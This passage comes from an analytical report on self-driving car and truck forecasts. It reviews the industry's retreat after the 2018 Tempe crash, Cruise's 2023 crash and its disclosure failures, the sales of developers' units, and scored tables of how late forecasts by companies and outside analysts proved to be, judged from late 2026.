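Chinese companies have also made the most progress away from fast traffic. In May 2025, 100 driverless electric trucks started work at an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Pony.ai has tested motorway convoys led by a truck with a human aboard, much as Locomation had planned.

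### How late the surviving forecasts are

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Lag by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving trucks available (MIT Technology Review, 2017) | 2022–27 | Aurora's service, from 2025 | None |
| Aurora launches driverless freight (2021) | End of 2023 | Launched May 2025; observer removed July 2026 | 16 months, or almost 31 without an observer |
| Aurora launches driverless freight (2024) | April 2025 | The same launch | A day, or almost 15 months without an observer |
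| Aurora runs without an observer (2025) | June 2026 | July 2026 | 3 weeks |
| Kodiak runs driverless from Dallas to Houston (early 2024) | End of 2024 | Not yet launched | 23 months, still open |
| Kodiak starts driverless long-haul service (2025) | End of 2026 | Not yet launched | Not yet due |
| Aurora has 200 driverless trucks | End of 2026 | Deliveries under way | Not yet due |

Aurora's forecasts became more accurate as the event came closer, whereas Musk's did not for most of a decade. Longer-range forecasts are still ambitious. The consultancy McKinsey projects that 13% of American heavy trucks will drive themselves by 2035, according to Troy (2025). That would mean several hundred thousand trucks. Roush expects to be building 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, and at that pace it would have built about 9,000 by 2035.

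## Why did the industry retreat between 2018 and 2023?

The retreat extended beyond the truck developers that closed in these years. Carmakers and ride-hailing companies also dropped the dates they had set for driverless cars, and several sold or shut the units developing the cars. The first major setback came on the night of 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

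### The Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing about 45 mph, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software classed her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

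At 45 mph a car covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. With a half-second delay and firm braking on a dry road, it can stop in about 39 metres. The sensors therefore detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but the system failed to work out what she was and where she was going.

Uber had also weakened the backups. It had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and its own system would not brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash. Uber left that to the safety monitor, who was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. It considered such lapses of attention a typical effect of supervising automation, so a monitor was a much weaker safeguard than companies had assumed.

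Two months after the crash, Uber closed its Arizona test operation, METRO Magazine reported. Uber could no longer meet its internal projections of thousands of robotaxis in 2019. But the crash did not stop the rest of the industry, and Waymo opened its service in the Phoenix suburbs, with monitors, less than nine months after it.

### Three admissions in 2019

*Ford CEO Hackett Sets Aside 2021 Autonomous Vehicle Deadline* (Meyer, 2017) reported that Jim Hackett, who replaced Mark Fields as Ford's chief executive in May 2017, was reviewing the company's self-driving plans by that August. In April 2019 Hackett told an audience in Detroit, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." Naughton reported that he still expected Ford's first self-driving car in 2021, but with "narrow" uses inside a geofence. Ford had already mentioned a geofence in 2016, so its plan had changed less than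 Hackett's remark suggests.

Three months later, Cruise gave up its plan to open a service in 2019. Its chief executive, Dan Ammann, said the company could not validate the cars' performance and safety in time, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Cruise had raised $7.25 billion and employed about 1,500 people, so it was not short of money. Ammann wanted to show that the cars would make the roads safer before the public used them, and showing that takes far more evidence than a good demonstration provides.

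That same month, Bryan Salesky of Argo AI, Ford's self-driving partner, said that cars meet "all kinds of crazy things" on the road and that these are "not all that infrequent". Engineers call this the *long tail*, the very large number of driving situations that are each rare but together common.

Daimler and Bosch had planned to offer an autonomous taxi service in Silicon Valley in 2019, according to GearBrain's *Daimler suffers 'reality check' with challenge of autonomous cars*. That November, Daimler's chief executive, Ola Källenius, announced a "reality check" and said the company would cut its robotaxi spending to a more suitable level. Making the cars safe in crowded cities was harder than its engineers had assumed. He also doubted the business because a full fleet would tie up a lot of capital for uncertain earnings, according to Reuters' *Daimler takes 'reality check' on robotaxis*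 (2019). Källenius saw no sense in being first and thought the technology would more likely suit long-distance trucks.

Volkswagen also said, in a presentation quoted by AM Online in April 2020, that it did not expect Level 4 or 5 on the road "in any practical timescale". It still completed a deal that year to invest $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit in Argo.

### Three sales

In March 2020, the pandemic forced Argo, Aurora, Cruise, Pony.ai and Waymo to suspend tests that needed a human driver, IEEE Spectrum reported. Over the next 13 months, three well-known developers were sold.

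| Developer | Buyer | Deal announced | Earlier valuation | Value in the deal | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | Amazon | June 2020 | $3.2 billion (2018) | $1.3 billion | Over $30 million a month |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Aurora | December 2020 | $7.25 billion (2019) | $4 billion | About $500 million a year |
| Lyft's Level5 | Woven Planet, part of Toyota | April 2021 | None known | $550 million | About $100 million a year |

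Zoox had little choice. IPS News reported that it had laid off more than 100 safety drivers in April and found few venture investors willing to fund it. Deal documents seen by Nellis and Lee of Reuters showed that it expected to run out of cash by July. Its plan to open a taxi service in 2020 was already behind schedule.

*Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) reports that Uber took a 26% stake in Aurora instead of cash for its unit, and also invested $400 million in the company. In effect, Uber paid to stop funding the work while keeping a share of any success. Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) puts the unit's reduced valuation at $4 billion. Uber wanted to make a profit in 2021, and investors including SoftBank had been urging it for months to reconsider self-driving.

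The pandemic had also hurt Lyft, whose revenue fell 61% in the quarter to June 2020, according to *Lyft sells self-driving unit to Toyota for $550M* (Crowe, 2021). Selling the unit, called Level5, helped Lyft bring forward its target for turning a profit, by its own adjusted measure, from the end of 2021 to the third quarter, the Los Angeles Times (2021) reported. The sale came five months before John Zimmer's original deadline for driverless cars to handle most Lyft rides.

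### Argo AI closes

Ford and Volkswagen announced in October 2022 that they were closing Argo, which had employed more than 2,000 people that July. Eighteen months before the announcement, Argo had been considering a stock-market listing. Ford wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion, and its finance chief, John Lawler, said it would take more than five years to earn a return, according to Naughton and Raymunt (2022), in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*.

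Jim Farley, Hackett's successor at Ford, told investors that the industry had spent more than $100 billion on Level 4 without finding a profitable business at scale. He said Ford no longer expected "a sudden moment like we used to" (MarketBeat, *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*). He thought Level 4 still needed cheaper and more reliable sensors, software that used less computing power, and neural networks that could drive more safely than people in complicated cities.

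When Ford's technology chief, Doug Field, called a robotaxi for dense cities "harder than putting a man on the moon", Waymo had been selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix for two years, and Cruise had been charging for them in San Francisco for several months. Ford's financial concerns were better founded, since neither service was profitable.

Ford had $32 billion in cash, so it could have kept funding Argo. It chose instead to spend on Level 2 and Level 3 systems, which it could sell sooner and to more people, and planned to move several hundred Argo employees to that work. Farley added that Ford might not have to develop fully autonomous technology itself, which left open the possibility of buying it later.

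In the same year, Zimmer pushed back his forecast for replacing Lyft's drivers by at least another decade. He was not ruling out robotaxis, since Lyft and the developer Motional launched a robotaxi service in Las Vegas that August, according to The Conversation. His revised forecast has held up so far, as people still drive most Lyft passengers.

### Cruise in San Francisco

While Ford was closing Argo, General Motors expected Cruise to bring in $1 billion of revenue in 2025, according to the Associated Press article *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*. California had let Cruise charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco since June 2022, at first only late at night. By September, Cruise had 100 robotaxis in the city and planned to have 5,000.

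Cruise's cars sometimes stopped unexpectedly in traffic. San Francisco County's transport authority complained that they blocked buses and got in the way of firefighters, and Cruise had to send technicians to move some of them. In December 2022 federal regulators opened an investigation into hard braking and cars that became stuck. In August 2023 California still allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet there.

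On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. According to Cruise, its car could not avoid hitting her. The car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop, dragging her about 20 feet. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

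A Level 4 car normally pulls over to make itself safe, but here pulling over added to the woman's injuries because the software had misjudged what had just happened. An attentive human driver would probably have realised that somebody might be under the car.

### What Cruise did not tell regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise planned to show the officials a 45-second video of the whole event and let the "video speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Some of the staff giving the briefings learned of the dragging only while watching the video, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

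Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first impact, and they kept giving journalists an incomplete account after they knew about the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part for what it said was a failure to disclose what the car did after the first impact. Cruise then stopped its cars across the country. Its chief executive left in November, and nine others, including senior managers, left in December.

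These details come mainly from an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead them. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its parent, General Motors, and that the firm wrote almost nothing about dealings between the two. The finding on intent also looks too generous now, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation of the crash. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

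General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 and taken in less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

Fortune (2024) questioned competition as an explanation, since Cruise had only one major rival, and said the crash was hard to ignore. Waymo was serving three metropolitan areas by then, while Cruise had returned to the road only with safety monitors. The two explanations are connected, because the crash and Cruise's handling of it set the company back more than a year, which made catching up more expensive.

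### Weighing the causes

Technical difficulty is the best explanation for the missed dates. Ford, Cruise and Daimler all acknowledged it in 2019, before the pandemic and while interest rates were still low. They could have blamed regulators instead, which makes their admissions somewhat more credible. But difficulty alone doesn't explain which companies gave up, because every developer faced it and Waymo overcame enough of it to open a driverless service in 2020.

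The pandemic helps explain why Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving units when they did, since both companies lost much of their income. It also interrupted testing for everyone. But Waymo raised $2.25 billion and opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, so the pandemic seems more likely to have delayed the industry by months than by years.

Interest rates rose too late to explain those sales. American rates were near zero until March 2022 and just over 3% when Argo closed. Higher rates hurt projects with distant profits most. A billion dollars due in ten years is worth about $610 million today to an investor who wants 5% a year, but only about $390 million to one who wants 10%. Aurora's shares lost about 80% of their value in 2022, and Argo could not find new investors. Higher rates probably hastened Argo's end, though Ford's doubts about the technology went back to 2019.

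Regulation did little to cause the retreat before 2023. Mercedes-Benz faced regulatory hurdles in several markets, but Arizona's rules were too loose to prevent the Tempe crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, and California let Cruise expand despite San Francisco's complaints. Safety incidents did more damage to individual companies than to the industry. Uber kept its self-driving unit for more than two years after Herzberg's death, and Waymo continued to expand in San Francisco after Cruise lost its permits.

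### Who carried on

Ford and General Motors had plenty of money, but the companies that continued also had owners or investors who would accept losses for longer. Alphabet, the parent of Google and Waymo, could pay for years of development from its advertising profits. The Conversation puts Waymo's losses at $4.8 billion in 2020 and $5.2 billion in 2021, though these figures are close to what Alphabet reported for all its experimental businesses. Amazon gave Zoox similar support, and Zoox survived without a public service.

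Ford and General Motors had the easier option of moving their self-driving engineers to driver assistance and selling the results in ordinary cars, while Waymo and Zoox had no other product. Tesla is an exception because it is a carmaker that persisted, but its customers were already paying for the supervised version of its software.

Uber and Lyft stopped developing driverless cars but still wanted to use them, and both have since turned to Baidu.

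## How late were the forecasts, judged from 2026?

To measure how late a forecast was, we need the date it came true. In the United States, most of those dates come from Waymo, which kept developing self-driving cars when Ford, Uber, Lyft and eventually General Motors stopped.

### Waymo since 2020

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public on 8 October 2020 in about 50 square miles of suburban Phoenix, according to Newser's *Waymo Launches Fully Driverless Ride Service* (2020). Waymo (2020) acknowledged that only 5–10% of its rides earlier that year had been driverless. It planned to bring safety monitors back within months to serve a larger area.

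Waymo's driverless service grew slowly at first. In December 2022 Waymo opened round-the-clock driverless trips between downtown Phoenix and a train station that serves the airport, which Waymo (2022) called the only service of its kind in the world. Its paid weekly rides later grew tenfold in 22 months. Quartz reported that Waymo was giving 50,000 a week across all its cities in May 2024 and 100,000 by that August. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, it passed 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026.

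Waymo's growth since March looks slower. In October 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) still reported more than half a million rides a week, with a fleet of roughly 4,000 cars. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that Waymo was operating in 15 American cities at the end of that month.

Waymo's service is less evenly spread than the number of cities suggests. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver. The three largest areas have about two-thirds of the cars. New cities also open in stages. Waymo began admitting riders in San Diego, Tampa and Denver in September, after tens of thousands of people had signed up, but didn't open the service to everyone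 with the app in San Diego and Tampa until 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

California publishes official counts, which are more useful than a company's round numbers. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the weekly peak in April. Ridership was weak in July and August, probably because Waymo's cars were off the freeways. Waymo had started carrying passengers on parts of two Bay Area freeways by late 2025, but it halted all freeway driving in spring 2026 and resumed gradually from the end of July.

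Hubbard also found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California that summer had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Lyft's and Uber's forecasts of cheap rides depended on cars spending less time empty as more people used them. One quarter's increase doesn't refute those forecasts, since Waymo may have been adding cars ahead of demand or preparing new areas.

Waymo's own targets have remained ambitious. In February 2026, when it served six metropolitan areas, Waymo (2026) wrote of "laying the groundwork" for rides in over 20 more cities that year, including Tokyo and London. It has since added about nine, all in the United States, and is still testing in Tokyo and London. If laying the groundwork counts as meeting the target, Waymo may meet it without carrying passengers in some of those cities.

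### Zoox

Zoox is much further behind. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so it needed an exemption from federal safety rules that Waymo's converted cars did not need. In August 2025 regulators let Zoox demonstrate the vehicle on public roads but not charge for rides, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). Zoox gave free rides until regulators granted a commercial exemption in July 2026.

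Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, at prices similar to those of the roomier, more expensive cars on ordinary ride-hailing services. Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) reported that rides in San Francisco, Austin and Miami were still free then, and that the exemption allows at most 2,500 vehicles in each of its two years. *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone* (Williams, 2026) reported that Zoox added its first airport service in September, also in Las Vegas. Zoox had aimed to start a robotaxi service in 2020, so it was 68 months late if only paid rides count, and up to a year less if free rides count too.

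### How to score a forecast

A fair score fixes the threshold first, without looking for the reading that gives the nicest answer. Two calculations follow:

*Lag = date of the event − last date the forecast allowed*

*Ratio = months actually waited ÷ months forecast*

A ratio of 1 means the event happened on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as the forecaster expected. If the event still hasn't happened, both numbers are minimums and grow every month.

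The delay and the ratio can each mislead on their own. Musk's January 2025 forecast of unsupervised rides in Austin was seven months late, but its ratio is 2.4 because he had allowed only five months. Nissan's 2013 pledge, if it meant a car that needs no driver, is almost six years overdue, yet it has a lower ratio, 1.8, because Nissan had allowed more than seven years.

In April 2019, Musk forecast that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, which allowed 20 months. Tesla gave its first rides without a safety monitor in January 2026, after 81 months. For those first few cars, the lag was 61 months and the ratio of actual to forecast time was about 4. Tesla had registered fewer than 2,000 driverless cars in Texas by December 2026, so it has not reached a million and the final lag cannot yet be calculated.

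Waymo's service exists, but it provides far fewer than the forecast million trips a day. Half a million rides a week is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the forecast. People often remember the forecast as being for 2020, which would make it almost six years overdue. Waymo and Jaguar's production schedule pointed to 2022 at the earliest, which makes it almost four years overdue.

Having fewer cars than planned explains only part of the shortfall. Waymo's 4,000 cars average about 18 paid rides a day each, while the 2018 Jaguar announcement implied 50. According to Stumpf, the news site Semafor reported that Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, the same number as in that announcement. At 18 rides each, they would provide about 360,000 rides a day. If weekly rides kept doubling every 11 months, as they did up to March 2026, Waymo would reach a million rides a day in autumn 2029, but its recent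 growth has been slower.

### Ten forecasts under two readings

Under the strict reading below, a forecast is met only when everything the forecaster specified has happened, including the scale, the place and the intended customers. Under the lenient reading, the first real instance counts, however small, even if it is in a different setting from the one forecast. A number has to be met under the lenient reading only when it is the whole point of the forecast, as with Lyft's "most rides". Under both readings, a vehicle doesn't count if it carries a person whose job is to watch the road or step in.

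All lags and horizons are approximate and in months. A plus sign marks a minimum, for a forecast still unmet on 5 December 2026.

| Forecast (made) | Due | Horizon | Strict reading | Lag; ratio | Lenient reading | Lag; ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo: unsupervised highway driving (Jul 2016) | Dec 2021 | 65 | Not on sale | 59+; 1.9+ | Not on sale | 59+; 1.9+ |
| Ford: high-volume driverless taxi (Aug 2016) | Dec 2021 | 64 | No service | 59+; 1.9+ | No service | 59+; 1.9+ |
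| Lyft: most rides driverless (Sep 2016) | Sep 2021 | 60 | Humans drive most | 62+; 2.0+ | Humans drive most | 62+; 2.0+ |
| Cruise: paid service in San Francisco (Nov 2017) | Dec 2019 | 25 | Permit for whole city at any hour, Aug 2023 | 44; 2.8 | Part of city, at night, Jun 2022 | 30; 2.2 |
| Waymo: self-driving service the public can call (Mar 2018) | Dec 2018 | 9 | Open to public, Oct 2020 | 22; 3.4 | Invited riders, summer 2019 | 7; 1.8 |
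| Waymo: a million trips a day (Mar 2018) | Dec 2022 | 57 | About 7% of the way | 47+; 1.8+ | About 7% of the way | 47+; 1.8+ |
| Baidu: self-driving cars on China's roads (Mar 2018) | Mar 2023 | 60 | None for private buyers | 44+; 1.7+ | Paid driverless taxis, Aug 2022 | −7; 0.9 |
| Tesla: a million robotaxis (Apr 2019) | Dec 2020 | 20 | Under 2,000 registered in Texas | 71+; 4.5+ | First rides without a monitor, Jan 2026 | 61; 4.1 |
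| Aurora: driverless freight (mid-2021) | Dec 2023 | 29 | No observer, Jul 2026 | 31; 2.1 | With observer, May 2025 | 17; 1.6 |
| Kodiak: driverless Dallas–Houston (Jan 2024) | Dec 2024 | 11 | Not launched | 23+; 3.1+ | Oilfield trucks, Dec 2024 | 0; 1.0 |

On the strict reading, none of the ten forecasts came true on time. Three have come true since, and seven have not yet. The median ratio of actual time to forecast time is at least 2, so a typical forecast on this list needed at least twice as long as its maker allowed. The list is not a random sample, because it consists of well-known forecasts by companies with something to sell and would miss cautious forecasts that nobody remembers.

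On the lenient reading, two of the ten forecasts came true on time, four came true late and four are still open. Baidu met its forecast with only ten taxis, running in the daytime in parts of two cities. Kodiak met its forecast only if slow trucks on private oilfield roads count as a substitute for trucks on a motorway between two large cities.

Some of the dates are debatable. Bloomberg's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reported that a few hundred early customers had ridden without safety drivers since the summer of 2019, so I use that as Waymo's lenient date. Waymo could even be counted as on time if the December 2018 launch with monitors qualifies. Cruise opened its service late and then lost it, so a forecast of a lasting service was wrong altogether.

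The ratios are a poor way to rank companies. Ford has a lower ratio than Waymo, although Waymo built the service it promised and Ford closed its self-driving developer. Ford's ratio is low because its forecast allowed five years, and the ratio will keep rising as long as Ford has no driverless taxis.

### Brooks's 20 predictions

Brooks keeps a separate tally of 20 dated predictions by major executives, which he collected in 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025. In January 2026, he reported that none had come true, either on time or late. The executives had withdrawn some of them.

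A lenient reading affects these two findings differently. "None has come true late" is hard to defend for any prediction that required only that driverless cars carry the public somewhere, because Waymo's cars have done so since October 2020. A prediction of this kind for 2022 or 2025 would even have come true on time.

Brooks's count of zero is much easier to defend for predictions that name a company, a mass market or a private buyer. Of the ten predictions in this report, Ford's, Lyft's and Volvo's pledges predate his collection, and all three fail on both readings. The tally therefore shows that executives did not deliver what they said their own companies would, but not that nobody delivered driverless transport. Brooks gets to zero partly because he doubts that any current service is truly driverless.

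### Does remote help disqualify a robotaxi?

Brooks writes that in 2017 people took it for granted that a self-driving car would be Level 4. But Waymo, Zoox and Cruise all relied on remote staff whom a car could call when it got stuck. Brooks considers this "somewhat less" than Level 4, though he accepts that advising a car is different from driving it remotely in real time.

Brooks describes an encounter outside his house in San Francisco. A Waymo car with nobody in it tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of it, and each time Brooks walked towards the car until it stopped. Eventually it turned and drove back up the hill. Brooks inferred that a remote worker had told it where to go. He thought a human driver would have understood the scene and turned round at once.

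SAE's definition of Level 4 allows remote advice but not remote driving. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) claims that the company's cars meet this condition, with no human driver controlling them "either in the vehicle or remotely". Stumpf, however, writes that Waymo needs staff to steer cars remotely out of traffic jams, which is remote driving if they do it in real time.

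SAE and Brooks disagree about what a self-driving car must be able to do without a human. SAE requires it to get to safety, while Brooks requires it to finish the trip, so a car that stops and waits for advice can meet SAE's standard but not Brooks's.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 complicated both tests. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came at once that replies were delayed and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo then paused its service. Stopping is the usual way for a Level 4 system to make itself safe, but cars stopped in a junction are a hazard for everybody else, including fire engines.

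SAE's definition is the better one for scoring a forecast that names Level 4, because the forecaster chose a term with a published meaning. Ford's pledge explicitly used SAE's term. Brooks has a stronger case about forecasts that promised savings from removing the driver, because paying remote workers reduces those savings. The size of the reduction depends on how often cars need help. Brooks wrote that they are believed to need it every few miles, but Hubbard's figures work out to about one assisted stop every 200 miles in California. That count may leave out advice given to moving cars.

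Waymo also uses people for jobs that no driving standard covers. Brooks notes that it pays gig workers around $20 for tasks like shutting a door that a passenger left open. A taxi driver does this for no extra pay, so a cost comparison should include these payments, even though they are irrelevant to whether the car can drive.

### How the definition changes the verdict

How we judge a 2016 prediction that America would have self-driving cars by the end of 2020 depends almost entirely on what the forecaster meant.

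| What counts as self-driving | First achieved in the US | Verdict on "by the end of 2020" |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi rides for invited passengers | Summer 2019 | Right, with over a year to spare |
| A driverless taxi service open to the public, with remote advice | October 2020 | Right, by less than three months |
| The same service in ten cities | February 2026 | 62 months late |
| A robotaxi service that never needs remote advice | Not yet | Wrong |
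| A private car that makes complete trips without a driver | Not yet | Wrong |
| Level 5 | Not yet | Wrong |

The first two rows use the weakest meanings, and few people in 2016 would have been satisfied with them. Lyft's president expected private car ownership to end in big cities, which is much more than a driverless taxi service covering 50 square miles of suburban Phoenix. But a sceptic who said in 2016 that no member of the public would ride in a driverless taxi by 2020 would also have been wrong.

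Nobody sells a Level 5 car or runs a Level 5 taxi service, and Brooks observes that no company claims to have one. Waymo, which has the most experience, still operates only inside mapped areas, and it only recently opened in Denver, where heavy snow is common. Every forecast that put Level 5 on the road by 2025 has failed, even if remote help is allowed.

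## Did outside forecasters do better than the companies?

Consultants, fund managers, academics and the public also predicted when driverless cars would arrive, and as a group they did little better than the companies. Some market analysts came close on the year a driverless taxi service would open, but overestimated by a factor of hundreds how fast people would switch to it. A few sceptics did best, though some of them expected driverless taxis to reach city streets far later than they did, or never.

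### Market forecasts

The boldest market forecast came from the think tank RethinkX. *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030* (Arbib and Seba, 2017) predicted that by 2030 fleets of driverless electric taxis would provide 95% of US passenger miles (a passenger mile is one person travelling one mile). The forecast assumed that regulators would widely approve Level 5 cars in 2021 and allowed ten years from then for the shift.

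The rest of the forecast followed from price. A private car is in use about 4% of the time. Arbib and Seba assumed that a taxi would be in use 40% of the time and last 500,000 miles, which would spread its purchase cost over far more travel. They put the cost in 2021 at 16 cents a mile, compared with 65 cents for a new petrol car and 34 cents for running an old one already paid for. They therefore predicted that people would abandon cars that still worked, and that the number of cars on American roads would fall from 247 million to 44 million, including 26 million robotaxis.

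Arbib and Seba tested their cost assumptions and got a range of 6.8 to 24.5 cents a mile. They suggested that approval might come sooner in some areas, in 2019 or 2020. They expected manufacturers to start building fully capable cars in 2017, and thought that regulation, not technology, would determine how much the cars could do by themselves.

The forecast has four years left, but almost no chance of coming true. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles in total without a driver. With one passenger in each car, that is 0.005% of the 4 trillion passenger miles that Arbib and Seba assumed for a single year. Waymo's rides doubled every 11 months up to March 2026. If it now drove 200 million miles a year and that distance doubled at the same rate, it would take about seven years to reach 1% of the assumed figure.

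Arbib and Seba's forecast covers the ten years after regulatory approval. Automotive Fleet's *Self-Driving EVs Will Dominate Roads by 2030* (2017) put only the calendar year in its headline, while RethinkX's *Transport-as-a-Service*, a page on the think tank's website, gives the ten years without a calendar year. Leaving out the calendar year makes the forecast much harder to prove wrong. The ten years would end in 2030 if counted from Waymo's public opening in Arizona, or in 2033 if counted from California's decision to allow paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco. If they start only when regulators approve a Level 5 car, they haven't started yet.

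The fund manager ARK Invest based its forecast launch date on how far Google's test cars drove between occasions when the engineer aboard had to take over for safety (Keeney 2017, *Mobility-As-A-Service*). That distance had tripled in a year to about 5,000 miles in 2016. Keeney assumed slightly slower improvement from then on and calculated that the cars would reach 50,000 miles by 2019. She considered that good enough for a commercial service because private cars break down about that often. But an uncorrected driving error is more dangerous than a typical breakdown because it can kill someone.

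Keeney's launch date was nearly right anyway. Waymo gave invited passengers driverless rides in 2019 and opened to the public in 2020. It had not reached her threshold, reporting only about 13,000 miles between takeovers in California in 2019, but it had started in quiet suburbs of Phoenix, where driving was easier. Keeney also correctly expected that cars would at first serve only selected places, and that a car that couldn't handle a situation would pull over and contact a remote worker for help.

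Her adoption forecast was much worse. She estimated that when Uber cut its San Francisco fares by about 60% in 2014, the distance people travelled in its cars rose eightfold. She expected robotaxis to increase travel even more, because she thought they would cost 35 cents a mile in 2020, a tenth of an ordinary taxi fare. She predicted that American robotaxis would pass 100 billion miles about five years after launch, or around 2024. Waymo's total by August 2026 was about 0.2% of that. Fares also hadn't fallen to 35 cents a mile in 2020.

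ARK also expected robotaxi networks to be worth more than $5 trillion within five years. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in 2026, although Tesla's share price also reflects hopes for robotaxis. Keeney (2017) argued in *What If Autonomous Taxis Arrive Late…?* that a late launch would not change the networks' value much. But for an investor who wants a 10% annual return, a five-year delay reduces the value of the same profits by 38%.

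In 2015, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) predicted a slower rollout. It interviewed experts at carmakers and suppliers, estimated how quickly costs would fall, and asked more than 1,500 American car buyers what they would pay. It also looked at cruise control, which took 15 to 18 years to reach a quarter of new cars. BCG concluded that carmakers would sell the first 600,000 fully autonomous cars in 2025 and 12 million in 2035, about a tenth of all sales.

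Nobody sold such a car to a private buyer in 2025. Waymo, Pony.ai, WeRide and Tesla together have about 11,000 robotaxis in late 2026, less than 2% of the number BCG expected carmakers to sell in one year. BCG did better on simpler features. It expected cars that could drive in a single motorway lane to arrive in 2015, and cars that could handle city streets at low speed to arrive in 2022. Tesla was selling both by those years, but only at Level 2.

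BCG worked out five alternatives to its main forecast. In four, customers or governments adopted the cars faster, and fully autonomous cars made up 12% to 19% of sales in 2035. In the fifth, a catastrophic failure turned the public against the cars and delayed mass adoption by years or decades. None of the five covered the possibility that engineers would need longer to develop the cars.

Other analysts chose later dates or vaguer quantities. IHS Automotive predicted in 2016 that annual sales of autonomous vehicles would rise from about 600,000 in 2025 to 21 million in 2035. The consultancy McKinsey wrote the same year that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous. *Gauging the disruptive power of robo-taxis in autonomous driving* (Ambadipudi, Heineke and colleagues, 2017), also from McKinsey, said only that personal mobility "could change profoundly in the next two decades".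 A Strategy Analytics study for Intel (2017) forecast a "passenger economy" worth $7 trillion in 2050. That figure includes savings in time and money, so it will be hard to check even in 2050.

Most of these models combine a launch date with an S-shaped adoption curve, in which sales start slowly, speed up and then level off. A common formula for the curve is

*share in year t = S ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))*

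where *S* is the final share, *m* is the year when adoption reaches half of that share, and *k* is the steepness. Before anyone has sold a driverless car, no sales data exist from which to estimate these three numbers, so analysts have to take them from other products or from assumed prices. BCG compared driverless cars with cruise control. Arbib and Seba pointed to solar panels and mobile phones, which had spread faster than mainstream analysts expected. These comparisons affected the forecasts more than anything the analysts knew about driving.

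| Forecaster | Quantity | Due | Assumed launch | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG (2015) | 600,000 fully autonomous cars sold in a year | 2025 | 2025 | Failed; none on sale to private buyers |
| IHS (2016) | 21 million autonomous vehicles sold in a year | 2035 | About 2020 | Not yet due |
| McKinsey (2016) | Up to 15% of new cars fully autonomous | 2030 | Not stated here | Not yet due; none on sale |
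| Arbib and Seba (2017) | 95% of US passenger miles | 2030 | 2021 | Not yet due; far below 1% |
| Keeney (2017) | 100 billion US robotaxi miles | About 2024 | 2019 | Failed; Waymo's total is about 0.2% of this |
| Strategy Analytics (2017) | $7 trillion "passenger economy" | 2050 | Not stated here | Not yet due |

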